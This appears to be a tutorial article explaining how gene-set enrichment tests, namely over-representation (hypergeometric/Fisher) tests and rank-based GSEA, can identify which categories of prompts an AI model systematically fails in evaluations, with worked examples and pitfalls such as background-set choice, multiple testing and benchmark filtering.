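# Finding the categories of prompts a model fails with gene-set enrichment tests

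## Gene-list analysis and how it maps onto model evaluations

Biologists use gene-set enrichment tests, a family of statistical methods, to work out what the genes on a list have in common. The list might contain the genes that are more active in tumours than in healthy tissue. For each of many known functional categories, such as "DNA repair", the analyst counts how many of the category's genes are on the list and compares that count with the number expected by chance. The arithmetic doesn't depend on genes, so the same tests can be applied to the list of prompts that an AI model got wrong in an evaluation. If the prompts are labelled by subject or skill, the tests can show which kinds of prompt the model systematically fails.

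Suppose a model fails 300 of the 2,000 prompts in an evaluation, where a prompt is one test item with a rule for marking the answer right or wrong. Its accuracy is 85%, but whoever decides what to fix needs to know what the 300 failures have in common. Anybody who reads all 300 will come away with a theme or two, even if there is none. They might settle on arithmetic, for example, because 48 of the failures were arithmetic problems. But they can't tell whether the model is unusually bad at arithmetic without also knowing how many arithmetic prompts it got right.

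Models with similar failure rates can fail in different ways. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) tested nine language models on giving answers in a prescribed data format. Three of them (gpt-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and gpt-4o) failed at 13.6%, 15.7% and 16.0%, with overlapping margins of error, yet each had a different dominant kind of error. Enrichment tests need categories of prompts that exist before the model is tested, but these are categories of faulty answers, which can be assigned only after it fails. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) comes closer to what the tests need. It altered 100 mathematics problems in seven ways and at several strengths, which gave 4,473 tests. Across four models, the strength at which a model broke down depended on the kind of alteration, and conflicting instructions and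 impossible premises caused problems for all four.

### How biologists came to test categories

Biologists met the problem in the 1990s, when DNA microarrays let them measure the expression (roughly, the activity) of thousands of genes at once. *Gene set enrichment analysis* (Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues, 2005) lists four difficulties with reading the results gene by gene. After correction for the number of genes, perhaps no single gene stands out from the noise. Or many do, and the interpretation then depends on the reader's expertise. Reading gene by gene also misses small changes across a pathway, a set of genes that do one job together, although a 20% rise in every gene of a pathway may matter more than a 20-fold rise in one. Finally, two laboratories that study the same disease often get lists that barely overlap. These difficulties carry over to prompts with little change. One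 failed prompt may be bad luck, and two benchmarks of the same ability may have no prompts in common.

The over-representation test, which checks whether a list contains more members of a category than expected by chance, dates back to at least 1999. In *Systematic determination of genetic network architecture*, Tavazoie, Hughes and colleagues (1999) used measurements of yeast gene expression at 15 points over two cell cycles. An algorithm sorted the 3,000 most variable genes into 30 clusters whose expression rose and fell together, and the paper compared each cluster with 199 functional categories from an existing database. In the first cluster, 64 of 164 genes coded for ribosomal proteins. The database listed 206 such genes in a genome of 6,220, so 164 genes drawn at random would include about five. The probability of drawing 64 or more was about 10⁻⁵⁴, by the hypergeometric formula for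 draws without replacement. The match was informative because the categories had not been used to form the clusters.

The Gene Ontology supplied enough categories for large-scale testing. *Gene Ontology* (Ashburner, Ball and colleagues, 2000) described a common vocabulary for what genes do, which the teams behind the fruit fly, mouse and yeast databases were building together. It has one branch for biological processes, one for the biochemical activities of gene products and one for the places in the cell where they act. Curators attach genes to its terms and cite the evidence. The terms form a hierarchy in which a term can have several parents. For example, DNA ligation, the joining of DNA strands, sits under replication, repair and recombination. In April 2000 the vocabulary had about 4,500 terms. It now has 39,906, with more than 1.1 million experimentally supported links between genes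 and terms, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025), which calls it the standard tool for enrichment analysis. In model evaluations, the category labels mostly come with the benchmarks.

The awkward first step in an over-representation test is choosing a cut-off for which genes go on the list. Khatri, Sirota and Butte (2012) point out in *Ten Years of Pathway Analysis* that a gene that narrowly misses the cut-off is treated the same as one that did not change at all. Rank-based tests need no cut-off, because they order all the genes by how much they changed and check whether a category's members are concentrated near one end.

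The best known of them, gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), appeared in 2003 in a diabetes study by Mootha, Lindgren and colleagues, *PGC-1alpha-responsive genes involved in oxidative phosphorylation are coordinately downregulated in human diabetes*. They measured over 22,000 genes in muscle from 43 men and, after correcting for the number of tests, found no gene that differed reliably between the diagnostic groups, so an over-representation test would have had an empty list to work on. They instead ranked the genes and tested 149 gene sets. The highest-scoring set was for oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells turn fuel into usable energy. Of its 106 genes, 94 were less active in the diabetic men than in the healthy ones, typically by only about 20%. A top score this high would occur by chance about 3% of the time, which is modest evidence, but Subramanian and colleagues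 report that other microarray studies and experiments in living organisms later confirmed the finding.

The 2005 GSEA paper revised the method and added a catalogue of 1,325 gene sets. It also addressed the complaint that gene lists from different studies do not overlap. Two studies of lung cancer survival had few individual genes in common, but GSEA linked several of the same gene sets to poor outcomes in both, including the genes that become more active in response to insulin. An evaluator would like a similar result from two benchmarks, where the prompts a model fails are different but belong to the same category.

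### Genes and prompts side by side

To carry the method over, an analyst needs a counterpart in the evaluation for each thing the biologist works with.

| Gene-list analysis | Model evaluation | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Prompt | Well: each is one item that is either on the list or off it |
| Gene set, such as a Gene Ontology term | Category: prompts that share a label | Well, if the labels come before the results |
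| Change in expression | Failure score, such as the share of repeated attempts that fail | Well: pass/fail is the two-valued case |
| Tissue sample | A model, or one run of a model | **Weakly:** there is often only one model |
| All the genes measured | Background set: all prompts that could have entered the failure list | **Weakly:** benchmark authors choose the prompts |

In the invented evaluation, the background set contains all 2,000 prompts and the failure list contains the 300 that the model fails. The base failure rate is the share of the background set that the model fails, which is 15%. One category, "arithmetic", has 200 prompts and 48 failures. It contains a narrower category, "unit conversion", with 80 prompts and 32 failures, just as DNA repair contains DNA ligation.

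The more technical of the two weak points is that a model evaluation has no counterpart to the tissue samples. The diabetes researchers had samples from 43 men, so they could shuffle the diagnoses among them a thousand times and see how often an equally striking gene set turned up. Each man's measurements stayed together, which preserved the correlations between genes. An evaluation of one model has a single column of results, so there is nothing to shuffle except the prompts. Running the same model again is more like taking a second biopsy from the same man, and doesn't add an independent sample. Subramanian and colleagues allow analysts with too few samples to shuffle genes, which corresponds to shuffling prompts, but they call this "not strictly accurate" and warn that it may produce false positives.

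Another problem is that benchmark designers choose how many arithmetic prompts to include, whereas researchers can't add ribosomal protein genes to yeast to get a firmer result. In *FailureScope* (2026), for example, 363 multi-turn tasks fall into 11 skill categories of between 26 and 38 tasks each, but users probably don't need the 11 skills in such even proportions. Designers can also easily turn one problem into many prompts. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) analyses 2,316 records from twelve models and cautions that they are not all separate problems, because they come from just eight problem structures, with the numbers changed and the text presented in eleven languages.

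Even the size of an effect depends on these choices. The model in the invented evaluation fails 24% of arithmetic prompts, which is 1.6 times the base rate. Adding 1,000 easy prompts on other subjects, all of which the model passes, would lower the base rate to 10%. The arithmetic failure rate would then be 2.4 times the base rate, although the model hasn't changed.

Biologists also get the background wrong, even though they can start from a complete list of genes. Tavazoie and colleagues compared their clusters with all 6,220 yeast genes, although only the 3,000 they had clustered could appear in a cluster. With the smaller background, the expected number of ribosomal genes in the first cluster could have been as high as 11 instead of five. The observed count of 64 is far above either number, but a weaker result might not have remained significant. The mistake is still common. Schuster de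 Oliveira, Giron dos Santos and Feltes (2026), in *A practical guide to functional enrichment analysis*, cite a finding that 75% of papers using these methods have methodological flaws, and they rank unsuitable backgrounds among the most worrying.

### Null hypotheses, p-values and effect sizes

A null hypothesis is the uninteresting explanation that a test is designed to rule out. For arithmetic, it is that the label is unrelated to failure, so the 300 failures are a random draw from the 2,000 prompts with respect to arithmetic. Such a draw would contain 30 arithmetic prompts on average. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, which here is the share of random draws that would contain 48 or more arithmetic prompts. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

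An effect size measures how large the difference is, rather than how surprising it is. The natural one here is fold enrichment, a category's failure rate divided by the base failure rate. It is 1.6 for arithmetic and about 2.7 for unit conversion, where the model fails 40% of prompts. In a larger evaluation, a smaller effect can produce the same p-value. If the invented evaluation were a hundred times larger, with the same base rate, an arithmetic category that failed at 15.9% would get about as small a p-value as the one that fails at 24% in the original. Its fold enrichment would be 1.06, and few developers would retrain a model over that. Schuster de Oliveira and colleagues want results tables to give fold enrichment alongside the p-values for each category, and evaluators should do the same.

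Testing many categories also produces more false findings. With 199 categories and a cut-off of 0.05, about ten would pass for each yeast cluster even if the clustering were unrelated to function. Tavazoie and colleagues therefore reported only p-values below 3 × 10⁻⁴, which reduces the expected number of false findings per cluster to about 0.05. The early version of GSEA was similarly strict, and many analyses with it found no categories. The 2005 version instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among the categories reported. If an analyst reports ten categories at a false discovery rate of 10%, about one of them is probably a fluke. The lung cancer results came from a list with a limit of 25%. That limit is reasonable when the next step is an inexpensive follow-up experiment, but too loose when the next step is a public claim about what a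 model cannot do.

### Fixed categories and free search

All of these tests use categories fixed before anyone looks at the failures. The alternative is to search the failures for groups that stand out, for example by asking a language model. *EvalTree* (2025), a method for profiling model weaknesses, includes a procedure called TextDiff, in which a language model reads some prompts that the tested model failed and some that it passed, then names the weaknesses. For the mathematics benchmark MATH, the instructions require exactly 20 weaknesses, so the procedure would list 20 even for a model whose failures were random. *TIDE* (2026), a newer diagnostic method, also includes a TextDiff prompt. A test on fixed categories can find no match, as often happened in the yeast study, where only half of the 30 clusters matched a functional category or had a significant DNA motif.

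Other searches are numerical and go through combinations of prompt properties (long or short, with or without a table) to find the groups with the highest error rates. They test so many groups that false positives are likely. Twenty yes/no properties, in combinations of up to three, define 9,920 groups, and about ten of those would reach a p-value of 0.001 by chance.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, 2026) reports that a search algorithm called SliceLine found groups with high error rates in samples from two real benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. Repantis's own method, JANUS, reports a property only if the difference in error rates beats a threshold set with decoys, and it confirmed nothing on either benchmark. Standard tests that shuffle the errors and correct for the number of candidates also confirmed nothing. Some of SliceLine's groups may still be real, because at the sample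 sizes Repantis used, JANUS rarely confirmed a pattern when the true gap was between 5 and 15 percentage points. The gap for arithmetic in the invented evaluation, 24% against 14% for all other prompts, falls inside that range.

A test that uses fixed categories can only find patterns that someone has thought to label. The third yeast cluster had a clear theme, RNA metabolism and translation, but the database spread its genes over several categories, so the scheme did not capture it. Likewise, an evaluation that sorts its prompts into algebra, geometry and arithmetic will miss a model's trouble with negation in all three. A free search can propose "negation" as a category, but the analyst then has to test it on prompts that the search did not use.

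## Testing whether a category is over-represented among failures

An over-representation test starts from a two-by-two table, which sorts every prompt in the background set by whether it belongs to the category and by whether the model failed it. This is the table for arithmetic in the invented evaluation:

| | Failed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 48 | 152 | 200 |
| All other prompts | 252 | 1,548 | 1,800 |
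| Total | 300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |

The p-value is the share of all possible lists of 300 prompts that contain at least 48 arithmetic ones.

As a smaller example, suppose an evaluation has ten prompts, four of them arithmetic, and the model fails three, including two arithmetic ones. There are 120 ways to pick three prompts from ten. Of these, 36 include exactly two arithmetic prompts (six ways to pick two of the four, times six ways to pick one of the others) and 4 include three. So 40 of the 120 include at least two arithmetic prompts, and the p-value is 40/120, or 1/3.

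For the general formula, let C(a, b) be the number of ways to pick b items from a. With N prompts in the background set, n failures, K members of the category and k failures among those members:

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i from k up to the smaller of K and n

This probability is the upper tail of the hypergeometric distribution. For arithmetic it is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, or about one random list in 3,800. For unit conversion, where the model fails 32 of 80 prompts and 12 would be expected by chance, it is 2.3 × 10⁻⁸. Both probabilities are too small if prompts in a category tend to fail together.

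This calculation is also called the one-sided Fisher's exact test. Fisher's test holds the row and column totals fixed and computes the probability of each table with those totals. Given the totals, the number of arithmetic failures determines the other three cells, so each possible table matches one term of the sum above. Swapping n and K doesn't change the result, so an analyst can also treat the 300 failures as fixed and imagine assigning 200 "arithmetic" labels at random, which is perhaps the more natural way to picture an evaluation.

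The one-sided hypergeometric test and the one-sided Fisher's exact test give identical p-values, but the biology literature is confusing on this point. *PlantGSAD*, a database of plant gene sets with an online test, offers the two as separate options and gives a hypergeometric formula for Fisher's test. *GOToolBox*, which describes a set of tools for Gene Ontology analysis, ranks Fisher's test as the less powerful of the two. A two-sided test also looks for categories with surprisingly few failures and gives a different p-value, so an analyst should choose between one-sided and two-sided tests before seeing the results.

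Fisher's test assumes that both sets of totals were fixed in advance. Benchmark designers fix the number of arithmetic prompts, but not the number of failures. This makes the test a little conservative, which hardly matters for 200 prompts but can matter for ten.

### Fold enrichment and the odds ratio

The odds ratio is another effect size, which compares a category only with the prompts outside it, whereas fold enrichment compares it with the whole background set. For arithmetic, the odds of failure are 48 to 152 inside the category and 252 to 1,548 outside, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.9.

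| Category | Failures | Expected | Fold enrichment | Odds ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 48 of 200 | 30 | 1.6 | 1.9 (1.4 to 2.8) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Unit conversion | 32 of 80 | 12 | 2.7 | 4.1 (2.6 to 6.5) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

Because arithmetic contains unit conversion, some or all of its excess may come from there, and this test can't tell.

Fold enrichment is easier to explain, but its maximum depends on the model's overall failure rate. If the model fails 15% of all prompts, a category in which it fails every prompt has a fold enrichment of 6.7. If it fails half of all prompts, no category can exceed 2. The odds ratio has no such ceiling, so it is better for comparing models of different strength, but people misread it as a ratio of failure rates. The model fails 40% of unit conversion prompts and 14% of the rest, so it fails unit conversion prompts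 2.9 times as often, although the odds ratio is 4.1.

The intervals in the table follow a recommendation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), which tests several kinds of error bar on simulated evaluations where the true values are known. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for a model's accuracy, based on the normal curve, contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For an odds ratio, the range of values that Fisher's test would not reject contains the true value at least 95% of the time, but it is much too wide when there are few prompts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, updates on the results and keeps the middle 95% of the resulting odds ratios. They use it to compare two models, but it works equally well for comparing prompts inside and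 outside a category.

Small categories are common. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, for example, spreads about 300 problems over 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three problems. If the invented evaluation had a category of three prompts and the model failed two of them, the fold enrichment would be high, at 4.4, but the p-value would be 0.06.

### When approximations mislead

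Some tools replace the hypergeometric distribution with the binomial, which treats the failures as 300 separate draws, each with a 10% chance of being arithmetic. As *GOToolBox* points out, this allows the same item to be drawn more than once. A prompt can enter the failure list only once, so the variance of the true count is (N − n)/(N − 1) times the binomial variance, or 0.85 times here. The binomial p-value for arithmetic is 8.0 × 10⁻⁴, three times the exact value. The binomial test is therefore conservative, and its error grows with the failure rate. For a model that fails half the prompts, the binomial variance is twice the true variance.

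A cruder shortcut replaces the binomial with a normal curve, but with small counts this can produce p-values that are too small. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, chose Fisher's exact test partly for this reason. They studied two LLM judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, which are language models used to grade the output of other models. The judges scored 1,600 news summaries that human experts had also rated. A sparse autoencoder broke each judge's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which either fires on a summary or doesn't. For each feature, Haldar and colleagues used 1,280 of the summaries to build a two-by-two table of whether the feature fired and whether the expert rating was high or low. They kept the features with a two-sided p-value below 0.05 and at least a small effect size.

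They justify the exact test with the example of a feature that fires on just five summaries, all rated high, when half of all summaries are rated high. The result is significant under the approximate binomial test, which uses the normal curve and gives a p-value of about 0.025. The exact p-value is 0.0625, so they would leave the feature out. The error comes from the normal curve, not from the binomial test as they claim. An exact binomial calculation also gives 0.0625, because the chance that five coin tosses all come up the same is 2 in 32. An evaluator would face the same problem with a category that has five failures. Software does the exact calculation instantly, so there is little reason to use either shortcut.

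For each rating criterion, the test selected 42 to 87 of the 132 to 152 features that ever fired in Gemma 3, and 44 to 75 of the 182 to 213 in Qwen 3.5. Haldar and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, but they repeated the selection 199 times with the expert ratings shuffled among the summaries. With shuffled ratings, an average of only 2 to 5 features per criterion passed for Gemma 3, with a similar drop for Qwen 3.5, so most of the original selections are probably not due to chance. Simple predictors built on the selected features usually matched the expert ratings better than the judges' own scores did.

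More features marked bad summaries than good ones in seven of eight comparisons. The experts gave high fluency ratings to 90.6% of the summaries, so a feature that fires only on fluent summaries can't rise far above that base rate, while one that fires only on poor summaries can fall far below it. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling on effect sizes could account for the imbalance on fluency and consistency, but not on relevance.

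### What a pass/fail cut-off throws away

The expert ratings in that study ran from 1 to 5, but the table has only two groups for them, so 4 and 5 became "high" and everything else "low". A summary rated 3 therefore counts the same as one rated 1. The rule also splits the coherence ratings almost evenly (622 high, 658 low) but the fluency ratings very unevenly (1,160 high, 120 low).

Evaluations lose similar information when they reduce several attempts at a prompt to a single pass or fail. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models six attempts at each of 544 prompts that most people find easy. For GPT-6 Luna, one of the weaker models, the failure list would contain about 15% of the benchmark if a failure means four wrong answers in four attempts, and about 39% if it means at least one wrong answer in four. Both rules are defensible, but a category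 in which the model fails occasionally could dominate the longer list and be missing from the shorter one.

With a single attempt per prompt, the analyst can't distinguish prompts the model sometimes fails from prompts it always fails. A prompt that the model gets wrong half the time has a 50% chance of entering the list of failures, and if it does, it counts as much as one the model never gets right. Across the 18 models, such inconsistent prompts accounted for roughly half of the shortfall on Kelly and colleagues' strictest measure, which requires every attempt at four related prompts to succeed.

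Biologists have no better rule for choosing the cut-off. Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, describe the usual choice as ad hoc. An evaluator can at least choose the cut-off before looking at the categories, then repeat the test with another reasonable one. If arithmetic is significantly over-represented only when a failure means "wrong in three or more of six attempts", the result is weak.

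### Which prompts belong in the background set

A prompt belongs in the background set if it could have entered the failure list. *Scalable context-dependent single-cell eQTL mapping reveals disease-relevant regulatory variation beyond static models*, a study of gene regulation in immune cells, follows the same rule by using the 16,636 genes it tested in T cells as its background. A background of only the genes that gave a significant result somewhere in the study would have hidden any function common to all of those genes. Similarly, comparing one model's failures only with prompts that some model failed will tend to hide weaknesses that all the models share.

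If the background is too wide, the results describe the sample instead of the condition under study, which *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank* calls sample source bias. For example, if the background is the whole genome, a gene list from muscle tissue will look rich in muscle genes regardless of the experiment's effect. Similarly, comparing the failures on a mathematics benchmark with a general pool of prompts will make the model look weak at mathematics, even if it gets 99% of the benchmark right.

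Evaluations often stop early, leaving some prompts without results. The budget for model calls ran out during the tests for *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of LLM judges, and one judge has results for 44 items on a task where most of the others have 260. Prompts that never ran are blank in a spreadsheet, and an analyst who counts only recorded failures will treat the blanks as passes. Suppose 400 of the non-arithmetic prompts in the invented evaluation never ran. The true background would be 1,600 prompts, and the number of arithmetic prompts expected among the failures by chance would be 37.5 instead of 30. Fold enrichment would drop from 1.6 to 1.3, and the p-value would rise about a hundredfold, from 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.029.

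**Prompts the model refused.** Benchmarks differ on whether they count a refusal as a failure. *JMed48k* (2026), which uses Japanese medical licensing questions, scores refusals, unreadable answers and missing results as wrong, so that a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, excludes answers it can't score. It excluded only 38 of 7,952 results, and counting the unreadable ones as wrong would have lowered Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0%.

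That is a small change in overall accuracy, but refusals tend to cluster, and a test on categories is sensitive to clusters. In *JudgeSense*, a Claude Sonnet model used as a judge refused 24.7% of the calls on one task and none on the other three. In *Humanity's First Exam*, refusals made up 3% of failed attempts, but they all came from Anthropic's models and fell mostly on a few groups of related prompts. If refusals count as failures, a category may be over-represented only because a safety filter blocks it. If the analyst drops them, the test leaves out prompts that the model might have got wrong. It seems best to run two tests, one comparing the refused prompts with all the prompts that ran, and the other comparing the wrong answers with all the prompts that the model answered. The analyst can test answers cut off by a length limit separately in the same way.

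Defective questions can make a category look like a weakness. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, all twelve models missed the same 107 questions, and some of these look defective. One refers to a figure that the dataset doesn't include, and another has a garbled correct option. In a third, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, but the keyed answer is to check the pulse. No clinician has reviewed the questions, so it isn't clear how many are faulty. If the ones with missing figures are mostly labeled "radiology", radiology will show up in the test as a weakness, with a very small p-value.

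A reviewer who doesn't know the results should decide which prompts are defective. The analyst should then remove those prompts from the whole table, including any that a model passed, because a wrong answer key can also turn a wrong answer into a pass. Deleting every prompt that all the models failed would remove the hardest valid questions along with the defective ones.

### Benchmarks that keep only the hard prompts

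Strong models now pass so many prompts that benchmark designers often throw out the easy ones. Kelly and colleagues accepted a new prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set of factual questions that none of five openly available models could answer. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started from 599 tasks and kept the ten simulated workplaces where three leading models did worst.

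This kind of filtering can remove the differences in failure rate that an over-representation test is meant to detect. For example, a designer might start with 1,000 arithmetic and 1,000 history prompts and keep only those that a panel of models failed, 200 in arithmetic and 50 in history. If a new model then fails half of the remaining prompts in each subject, both subjects have a fold enrichment of 1, and the model seems to have no particular weakness. But if it would have passed all the discarded prompts, its failure rates on the original pool are 10% in arithmetic and 2.5% in history. The filtered benchmark reflects this fourfold difference only in the sizes of its categories, which the test doesn't treat as evidence of a weakness.

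FACTS filtered its questions with openly available models to avoid favouring or penalising the commercial models to be evaluated. That makes the ranking of models fairer, but it doesn't restore the lost differences between categories, since different models often struggle with the same subjects. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused, then checked whether the five families gained an advantage. Only two of them scored well above models that had played no part in the filtering. The check used overall safety scores, so it would not reveal a change in the mix of categories.

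Filtering can also remove an entire category. After checks for ease and quality, three of the 23 skills planned for *Humanity's First Exam*, including arithmetic with dates and times, had no prompts left. *APEX-Accounting* removed 24 tasks in which the right response was to decline or ask for clarification, so no test on that benchmark can show that a model fails to ask. An evaluator should try to get the number of prompts in each category before and after filtering, because without those counts a finding applies only to the prompts that remain.

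### How often published analyses get it wrong

Biologists have had more than two decades to learn these lessons, but most published analyses still don't apply them. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of open-access articles from 2019 and found 235 enrichment analyses in 186 of them. In 95% of the over-representation analyses, the background was inappropriate or not described. Of the analyses that ran a statistical test, 43% did not correct for testing many categories. Only 15% of all the analyses were free of major problems. In a larger sample of 1,630 analyses, those from highly ranked journals and frequently cited articles did hardly any better.

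Some of those analysts may have used the right background without reporting it, so the 95% is an upper limit on the true error rate. But the errors do change results. Wijesooriya and colleagues reanalysed seven gene-expression datasets with the correct background (the genes that the experiment detected) and with the whole genome. On average, only 44% of the categories found by either analysis appeared in both. Using the wrong background distorted over-representation results more than omitting the correction did. Wijesooriya and colleagues had not yet checked whether the conclusions of the articles in their survey would hold under a proper analysis.

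### Two software faults and a comparison with rank-based tests

*Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora, 2024) describes faults in popular tools that may produce a wrong answer even when the analyst supplies the right background. Some tools silently delete every gene that belongs to no category in the chosen database, which shrinks the background and makes enrichment look weaker than it is. In six of seven real datasets, fixing this raised the number of significant categories by 31% to 94%, and in the seventh the number of significant Gene Ontology terms rose from 8 to 54. The effect was largest for databases that cover few genes.

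In an evaluation, the equivalent is a prompt without a label. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 invented prompts belong to no category and the model fails 40 of them. A tool that deletes them leaves 260 failures among 1,500 prompts, so the base failure rate rises to 17.3% and the fold enrichment of arithmetic falls from 1.6 to 1.4. If someone checked the unlabeled prompts and no category applied, they belong in the background. If nobody checked, some may be arithmetic, so it is safer to leave them out or label them first.

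The other fault is that some tools ignore categories with no genes on the list when they correct for multiple tests. An evaluator who tests 100 categories and finds 40 with no failures has still run 100 tests, and correcting for only 60 makes the remaining results look more reliable than they are. Ziemann and colleagues found that this made little difference for lists of 2,000 genes but had a marked effect on lists shorter than 500, especially when the categories were small. In extreme cases, about half of the significant results changed. A list of 300 failed prompts is short enough for this fault to matter.

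Only four of the 15 tools that Ziemann and colleagues checked (Panther, STRING-DB, ShinyGO and fora) were free of both faults, and all 15 treat the background list as optional. The widely used R package clusterProfiler had both faults, although its maintainers have added an option that fixes the deletion of genes. For an evaluation with a few dozen categories, the simplest approach is probably to run Fisher's test directly on each two-by-two table instead of using gene software.

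To measure the effect on accuracy, Ziemann and colleagues simulated experiments with 200 random sets of 30 genes each, in which 5% of the sets were truly altered. They ran 1,000 simulations at each noise level. They scored each method on precision, the share of reported sets that were truly altered, and recall, the share of truly altered sets that it reported. Fixing both faults in clusterProfiler improved precision by 9.7% but reduced recall by 11.7%, partly because the default version had found more of the altered sets by being too lenient.

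The rank-based program fgsea, a fast version of GSEA, did far better than any of these tests. Its precision of 0.939 was similar to that of the over-representation tests, but its recall was 64.2% higher than that of fora, a fault-free over-representation test, and 44.9% higher than that of the default clusterProfiler. Its precision also fell less as the noise increased. These results call for caution because the sets were random and each gene had its own noise, so genes in the same set did not tend to vary together, whereas in real data they do.

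Ziemann and colleagues also compared the methods on real data from 37 lung cancer patients. They ran each method on all the patients, then on random subsets, and checked how many of the original findings reappeared. With five patients, fgsea typically recovered 73.3% of its findings and fora 41.5% of its own. A smaller share of fgsea's subset findings than of fora's were unsupported by the full data. Since each method was judged against its own full-data results, this measures consistency more than correctness, but the result agrees with the simulation.

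They recommend rank-based tests whenever the data allow a ranking, and over-representation tests for items that fall into two groups. An evaluation with one attempt per prompt, marked right or wrong, gives only two groups. The failures are all tied, so they can't be ranked, and Fisher's test loses no information. Rank-based tests improve recall only when each prompt has a graded score, for example from repeated attempts or partial credit.

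## Rank-based tests on graded failure scores

When prompts have graded failure scores, gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) can use information that a pass/fail cut-off discards, which can change the result substantially. For oxidative phosphorylation in the diabetes data, Subramanian and colleagues report a p-value of 0.08 with a hypergeometric test and 0.008 with GSEA.

### Walking down the list

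GSEA sorts the prompts from highest to lowest failure score and goes down the list keeping a running sum, which starts at zero. The sum goes up at each member of the category and down at every other prompt. In the simplest version, each step up is 1/K and each step down is 1/(N − K), where K is the number of members and N the number of prompts, so the sum ends at zero. The enrichment score is the running sum's value furthest from zero. A high positive score means the members are concentrated among the prompts the model fails most, and a strongly negative one means they are concentrated among the prompts it handles best.

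Suppose a category's four members rank 1, 2, 4 and 7 among ten prompts. Each member adds 0.25 to the running sum, and each of the other six prompts subtracts 0.167. The p = 0 column in the table shows this sum, and the p = 1 and p = 2 columns use weighted steps.

| Rank | Failure rate | Member? | Sum, p = 0 | Sum, p = 1 | Sum, p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | yes | 0.250 | 0.357 | 0.442 |
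| 2 | 0.9 | yes | 0.500 | 0.679 | **0.801** |
| 3 | 0.8 | no | 0.333 | 0.512 | 0.634 |
| 4 | 0.6 | yes | **0.583** | **0.726** | 0.794 |
| 5 | 0.5 | no | 0.417 | 0.560 | 0.627 |
| 6 | 0.4 | no | 0.250 | 0.393 | 0.460 |
| 7 | 0.3 | yes | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.2 | no | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 9 | 0.1 | no | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 10 | 0.0 | no | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The unweighted sum peaks at rank 4. By then the walk has passed three of the four members and one of the six other prompts, so the enrichment score is 3/4 − 1/6, or 0.583. There are 210 ways to place four members among ten ranks, and 31 of them give a score at least this high. GSEA compares a positive score only with other positive scores, which make up about half of the total, so the p-value is about 0.3. With only ten prompts, having three of the four members near the top is not statistically significant.

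### What the exponent does

In the full method, a member's step up depends on its score. If r_j is the score of the prompt at rank j and p is an exponent that the analyst chooses:

P_hit(i) = (sum of |r_j|^p over the members at ranks 1 to i) / (sum of |r_j|^p over all members)

P_miss(i) = (number of non-members at ranks 1 to i) / (N − K)

The enrichment score is the value of P_hit(i) − P_miss(i) that is furthest from zero. With p = 0, every member counts the same, and the score is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. With p = 1, a member that the model fails every time moves the sum twice as far as one that it fails half the time. In the ten-prompt example, changing p from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0.583 to 0.726. With p = 2, the two worst prompts have so much weight that the peak moves up to rank 2.

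The 2003 version of GSEA used equal steps, which gave high scores to gene sets bunched in the middle of the list, so Subramanian and colleagues added the weights. When they ranked genes by how differently male and female cells expressed them, a set of immune-system genes with no link to sex had a p-value of 0.023 under the old method and 0.54 under the new one. For a set of genes known to be more active in female cells, the p-value fell from 0.007 to below 0.001.

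The paper's *Supporting Text* recommends p = 1 for nearly everyone, because it lets a set score well when only some of its genes change together. A set of 40 genes that the tumour suppressor p53 switches on was significant with p = 1 but not with equal steps, because the genes had split into two groups and only one was near the top of the ranking. The *Supporting Text* also suggests p above 1 for large sets in which only a small part should respond, and p below 1 to penalise sets whose genes don't change together.

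This advice may not carry over to failure rates. GSEA ranks genes by a correlation that runs from positive to negative, so genes in the middle score near zero and hardly move the sum. Failure rates run from 0 to 1, so a prompt in the middle of that range still gets half the maximum weight, and only prompts that the model always passes get none. A category whose prompts all have middling failure rates could therefore still score well. Subtracting the average failure rate from every score would put zero back in the middle. The GSEA FAQ recommends equal steps (p = 0) when the exact size of the ranking score has no direct meaning. *GSEAPreranked (v7.4.x)*, Birger and Eby's documentation for running GSEA on a list the user has already ranked, recommends them whenever there is doubt. For prompts, p = 0 seems the safer default.

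### Adjusting for category size

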